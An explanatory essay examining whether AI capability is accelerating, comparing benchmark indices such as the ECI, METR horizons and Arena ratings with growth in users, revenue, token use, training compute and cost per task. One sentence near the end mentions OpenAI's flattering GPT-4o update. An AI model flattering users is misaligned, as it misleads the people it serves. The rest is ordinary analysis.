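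METR's suite also combines tasks of different sensitivity, some that take a person seconds and others that take minutes or hours. A long task usually requires many correct steps in a row. If a model's success rate per step rises from 95% to 98%, its chance of completing a 20-step task rises from 36% to 67%, while its success rate on single-step tasks rises by only three points. The share of tasks solved starts to grow faster at about 25%, close to the point where models had no more seconds-long tasks left to solve. METR's horizons and the ECI may therefore have sped up together because models reached the more sensitive tests in both, in which case the two speedups are not independent evidence.

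WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope and did not accelerate, which fits this explanation and Epoch AI's equally well. In two cases, reasoning models also scored higher than non-reasoning models released within days of them. In December 2024, o1 had an ECI of 142.7, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same week and classed as non-reasoning by Epoch AI, had 135.2. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 4 points ahead of GPT-4.5, released three days later. If steeper tests simply inflated the scores of all recent models, they would not produce these gaps. Reasoning models were better at what the tests covered, but the gaps might be smaller on a more varied set of tests.

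If the acceleration disappeared when each model's ECI was recalculated using only tests that existed at its release, the new tests would be the likely cause. Epoch AI's April study did not include that calculation. For now, training in reasoning is the simpler explanation, though the size of the speed-up is in doubt. The seam in METR's tasks cannot explain the growth since early 2025, because models had already passed it by then.

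### The speed-up and conversation

Epoch AI warns against generalising from its result. The three measures that accelerated mostly concern programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have deliberately focused their work. Progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check, which include most of conversation.

The Arena ratings from earlier allow a direct comparison:

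| Step | Time between releases | Gain in ECI | Gain in Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 14 months | 2.6 | 37–102 |
| GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 months | 26.2 | 121–161 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5 | 4 months | 7.5 | 1 |

The ECI grew about seven times as fast in the second period as in the first, though GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the true factor could be much smaller. Arena ratings grew at most three times as fast, and possibly no faster. Between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, the ECI rose by more than half a year's worth of progress in four months, while Arena ratings barely rose.

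The ECI and the Arena votes must be measuring partly different abilities, because they also rank models in a different order. GPT-5 is 4 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro on the ECI and more than 12 above GPT-4.5, yet both of those models rank above GPT-5 on Arena. Stretching or compressing an axis changes the distances between models but not their order, so a different choice of axis cannot explain the disagreement between the two measures.

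Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot capture everything a model can do, and that their tests probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning. Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on a programming test and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives a more extreme example, in which most people find the puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but do little better than guessing on advanced science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single ranking suits both people and models, and its index uses four separate skills instead of one.

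Similarly, a higher ECI does not always mean greater skill in conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 has a slightly higher ECI than Meta's Muse Spark (155.0 against 152.6, with overlapping intervals), but it scored almost 20 percentage points lower on MultiChallenge.

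## Are use, spending and computing power growing exponentially instead?

Arena ratings barely rose for most of 2026, while AI companies reported rapid growth in users, sales and spending. Users, dollars and computing operations can be counted, so we can check whether they have grown exponentially. Some have come close, but none of these counts measures how well a chatbot converses.

### A chatbot can gain users without improving

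The number of people using a chatbot can grow exponentially even if its answers never improve. Suppose a chatbot has one million users and its developer never changes the model. If each user persuades one more person to join every year and nobody leaves, it will have two million users after one year, four million after two and about a billion after ten. Growth slows only when users run out of people to persuade, so the complete curve is S-shaped. A price cut or a preinstalled app would make it steeper.

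A better chatbot can also lose users, for example if its developer puts it behind a subscription. In a similar move, Google removed free Gemini accounts' access to the Flash and Pro models on 9 October 2026 and left them only the smaller Flash-Lite, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Less than three weeks later, Google's parent company Alphabet announced that the app had passed one billion monthly users. A user left with a weaker model counts toward that total the same as before.

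Users also move between chatbots. Among seven assistants that the market research firm Comscore tracks in the United States, ChatGPT's share of prompts fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore gave no margins of error. ChatGPT's smaller share does not mean that it got worse. People may not even have used it less, because the total number of prompts may have grown.

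Revenue can also change independently of conversational ability. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the latest quarter it had reported by early December, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) and Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The Arena rating of Anthropic's best chat model rose by three points between June and late September.

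### Has the number of users grown exponentially?

For ChatGPT it did for about two years. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists the weekly user figures that OpenAI has published since November 2023. If growth is exponential, each doubling should take equally long:

| Weekly users at the start | Weekly users at the end | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million (November 2023) | 200 million (August 2024) | 9 months |
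| 200 million (August 2024) | 400 million (February 2025) | 6 months |
| 400 million (February 2025) | 800 million (October 2025) | 8 months |
| 800 million (October 2025) | 1.6 billion | not reached after 14 months |

The first three doublings of ChatGPT's weekly users took similar times, with the number growing by a factor of about three a year. At that pace, it would have reached 1.6 billion by the summer of 2026. It was 1.2 billion in the autumn, and OpenAI still gave the figure as "more than 1.2 billion" in December. Over the year to October 2026, the number grew by a factor of 1.5. Growth was slower than linear, since ChatGPT added about 550 million weekly users in the year to October 2025 and about 400 million in the following year.

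ChatGPT's user growth slowed more than OpenAI had planned for. In July, it was still approaching one billion weekly users, about seven months behind the company's original plan, according to a report by The Information cited in Darth Sahara's *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю* (2026).

These figures are too coarse to show what happened from month to month. OpenAI chooses when to announce its user numbers and rounds them, often to "more than" some milestone. Its published weekly total rose by only about 100 million between February and late August 2026, and then by 200 million within a month or two. OpenAI also reported monthly users instead for a time, announcing one billion in June. A monthly total is normally higher than a weekly one because it includes people who open the app only once or twice a month. Gemini's one billion is also a monthly figure, so its weekly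 total is probably further below ChatGPT's weekly 1.2 billion than the published numbers suggest.

Gemini's growth has slowed too. Its app's monthly users grew 54% in the year to autumn 2026, from 650 million to just over a billion, but only about 5% in the last three months. Both chatbots now have so many users that the world's population limits how many more times they can double. Three more doublings would give ChatGPT 9.6 billion weekly users, more than there are people on Earth.

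The number of paying customers has grown faster. OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and over nine million business users in February 2026, and more than 100 million paying customers in total in December. At that rate, the number grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year. Media outlets estimated that it was 15.5 million at the end of 2024 and 35 million in mid-2025, so growth in paying customers has probably slowed too.

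The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, but it changed the wording of its question in November 2025, so a difference between earlier and later answers may not reflect a change in use. The share of firms using AI also could not grow exponentially for long, because it cannot exceed 100%.

### Revenue and tokens come closer

OpenAI's revenue has grown at a much steadier rate than its user numbers. Companies usually report annualised revenue, or run rate, which is often one month's revenue multiplied by 12:

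| Date | OpenAI's annualised revenue | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 3 |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | 3.3 |
| September 2026 | almost $50 billion | 3.4 |

The last factor is a yearly rate calculated from nine months of growth. There are only four points, but they lie close to an exponential with a doubling time of seven to eight months.

In October, Reuters and Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Nears $50 Billion, Less Than Reported* (2026) both put OpenAI's recurring revenue at around $50 billion. About ten days earlier, on 29 September, Mills (2026) had reported in *Scoop* that it was nearing $70 billion, which would have meant a sharp acceleration, to growth by a factor of 5.3 a year. The higher figure came from an attempt to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, leaves out sales through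 cloud partners such as Amazon. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), investors took a figure of $40 billion from August, heard that revenue had grown by 70%, and increased the August figure by that percentage.

Run rates can mislead even without such mistakes, because one good month sets the figure for a whole year. Revenue over a completed period is more reliable. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and by December its chief financial officer put quarterly revenue at $10 billion. Four quarters at that level would total $40 billion, still below the annual run rate based on September alone.

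Google publishes two counts of the tokens its models process. One covers all its products, and Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) gives it for three successive years:

| Date | Tokens per month | Growth factor over the year |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | |
| May 2025 | about 480 trillion | 49 |
| May 2026 | over 3,200 trillion | 7 |

Growth by a factor of seven is very fast, but the factor fell from 49 to seven, so it was far from constant. The second count covers only tokens that developers and companies process by connecting their own software to Google's models. By Rijo's figures, it was 7 billion a minute in the third quarter of 2025, then 10, 16, 22 and nearly 32 billion in the following four quarters. It grew by a factor of between 1.4 and 1.6 each quarter, doubling about every five and a half months. Of all the measures of use here, it is the closest to exponential growth, though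 it covers only one year. Google might have sold even more, since its chief executive said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) that a shortage of supply was still holding the company back.

Token use can grow without any increase in conversations. Suppose a chatbot used to answer a question in 300 tokens, and its successor reasons for 3,000 tokens before giving a 300-token answer. Token use has risen elevenfold, but the user has still asked one question and received one answer of the same length. Agents that read files and operate software add many more tokens without anyone chatting.

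### How much has computing power grown?

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power developers use to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, doubling in a little over five months. This is one of the clearest exponential trends in AI, and it has lasted for many doublings.

Developers have also learned to get more out of the same computing power. For example, according to the corrected formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, DeepMind could have matched the prediction error of Gopher, its predecessor to Chinchilla, with about half the computing power by training a smaller model on more text. Such improvements are called gains in algorithmic efficiency. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a fixed level of text prediction had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of five to 14 months.

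"Effective" computing power combines the two. If computing power grows fivefold a year and the amount required halves every eight months (a factor of 2.8 a year), effective computing power grows by a factor of 14 a year. That figure depends on the eight-month halving time, which is for predicting text and may not apply to following a correction or keeping track of a long conversation.

### How exponential inputs produce linear gains

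If a score rises by b points every time computing power increases tenfold, then

score = a + b · log₁₀(C)

where C is the computing power and a is a constant. If C grows by a factor g every year from a starting value C₀, the score after t years is

score = a + b · log₁₀(C₀) + b · log₁₀(g) · t

Only the last term changes with time, and it rises by the same amount every year, so the exponential becomes a straight line. The forecasters of early 2025 saw this pattern on Arena.

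The relation need not be logarithmic. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, describe research with a formula that economists use for factories:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is the output of research, K the available computing power, L the number of researchers and A their general productivity. The value of α, the exponent on K, comes from how research organisations in the United States divide the value they produce, not from a fit to the AI data. About 80% of that value goes to employees, which in economic theory implies that α is about 0.2. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years, and 32 raised to the power of 0.2 is 2. With everything else unchanged, output therefore doubles every ten years, as the numbers of AI papers and patents did over the long run. In this formula, exponential growth in computing power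 produces exponential growth in output, but with a doubling time five times as long.

An index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from thousands of machine-learning tests grew faster, doubling every two and a half to three years. They suggest that their estimate of computing power is too low for recent years, because AI has received a growing share of the world's computers. If computing power for AI doubled every six months, the formula would give a doubling time of two and a half years, which is consistent with the index's growth. But the index also rises when researchers introduce new tests, so part of its growth comes from the field growing rather than from systems improving.

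The right formula depends partly on the scale of the score. On Arena, the first formula suits the ratings and the second suits the odds of winning a vote.

### What happens if spending grows more slowly?

Growth in computing power comes partly from cheaper chips and partly from larger budgets. Douglas and Verstyuk estimate that computing power per dollar doubles roughly every two years, which is a factor of 1.4 a year. The rest of a fivefold annual increase, a factor of about 3.5, has to come from more spending, longer training runs or a larger share of existing chips. The following table counts all of that as spending and uses an invented figure of 40 rating points for a chatbot's gain from each tenfold increase in effective computing power. A different figure would change every row in the same proportion.

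| Spending on training each year | Computing power | Effective computing power | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| grows 3.5-fold | ×5 | ×14 | 46 |
| doubles | ×2.8 | ×8 | 36 |
| stays the same | ×1.4 | ×4 | 24 |

Even with constant spending, progress would continue at about half its former pace. The last row of the table probably overstates progress, because researchers need computing power for experiments to discover better methods. If budgets stopped growing, algorithmic efficiency would likely improve more slowly too.

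Spending could realistically slow. Alphabet's capital spending, which includes its AI data centres, was $31 billion in 2022, according to Boursorama's *Google place Gemini au coeur de sa stratégie de croissance* (2026). The company has said it could reach $205 billion in 2026. Growth would then average 60% a year, while Alphabet's revenue grew by 25% in the year to the third quarter.

ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) reports that the company invested $51.4 billion in that quarter and took in $127.6 billion. Capital spending was about 40% of revenue. If both kept growing at their current rates, spending would exceed revenue in less than four years. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Alphabet already spent $9.1 billion more than its business generated in the quarter, the second shortfall in a row, and that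 it issued $28.7 billion of debt and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. Analysts expect the shortfalls to continue well into 2027.

Investors can fund such a gap for some time, and faster revenue growth could close it. Alphabet also uses many of its data centres to run search, video and other companies' software, so its total spending is only a rough guide to what it spends on training. Still, spending cannot outgrow revenue indefinitely, and computing power for training depends on that spending.

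### The same ability at a lower price

A chart of the best score each month leaves out one kind of progress altogether, which is that a given level of ability becomes cheaper. Arena shows this by plotting each model's text rating against what it costs to run. These are some of the values from its November 2026 edition:

| Model | Rating | Price per million tokens | Typical cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
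| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | $8 | 5 cents |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | $8 | 3 cents |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | $6 | 8 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | $16 | 8 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 | $20 | 7 cents |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,498 | $3 | 1 cent |

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, no other company's model had reached its rating. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in September, is rated only five points lower, which means voters would prefer Opus 4.6 in 50.7% of direct comparisons. Flash costs about a seventh as much, both per token and per task. (Arena rounds costs to whole cents, so Flash could actually cost between a quarter and a fifteenth as much per task.) The highest rating hardly moved over those seven months, but the price of nearly the same rating fell by about 85%.

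The chart also shows that Granite 4.1 8B, the small IBM model that ranks slightly above the original GPT-4, costs about a cent per task. GPT-4 was the best chatbot available in March 2023.

The chart covers a single date, so we can't use it to calculate how fast prices fall each year. That rate would also depend on whether we track the price per token or per task, because a model with cheaper tokens may use more of them. Claude Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 4.6 but about a cent more per task. Gemini 4 Neon is cheaper per token than Argon, but a typical task costs more than twice as much.

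Part of the difference comes from how long the user lets a model reason. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both cost $40 per million tokens. Arena tested Fable 5 at the "high" setting, where a typical task cost 14 cents, and Fable 5.1 at "max", where it cost 46 cents. Fable 5.1 scored two points lower, so the extra spending brought no improvement that voters noticed in ordinary chat.

The cost per task is therefore a better measure than the price per token of how quickly a given quality of conversation is getting cheaper. The price per token is easier to look up, because companies publish it, but it exaggerates the fall in cost whenever newer models write or reason at greater length. The cost per task still depends on which tasks are measured, since a question about the weather needs far less reasoning than a tax problem.

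### How use can improve conversation

Use and ability are separate, but each can affect the other. Users' ratings and corrections give developers training material, though more feedback does not always improve a model, as OpenAI found with its flattering GPT-4o update.

Revenue pays for computing power. If OpenAI's revenue keeps tripling every year and the company spends a constant share of it on training, its training budget will triple every year too. Computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, so that budget would buy about 4.2 times as much computing power each year, close to the fivefold growth of the past. If revenue growth fell to a factor of 1.5, the recent growth rate of ChatGPT's user numbers, the same share would buy only 2.1 times as much. Growth in use therefore helps keep the inputs growing exponentially, but it does not change how much each increase in computing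 power raises a score.

More use can also leave less computing power for training, because a chip answering customers' questions can't train the next model at the same time. Companies can ease this conflict by making answers cheaper. Pichai said in July that Google had cut the cost of responses in AI Mode, its conversational search, to the lowest level since launch while making them more capable.

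Lower costs also let companies offer better models to people who pay little or nothing. Suppose a company moves its free users from a model rated 1,350 to one rated 1,450 and leaves its best model unchanged. Those users would prefer the new model's answers in about 64% of direct comparisons. Conversation would improve noticeably for most of the company's users, even if the top leaderboard score did not rise that year.
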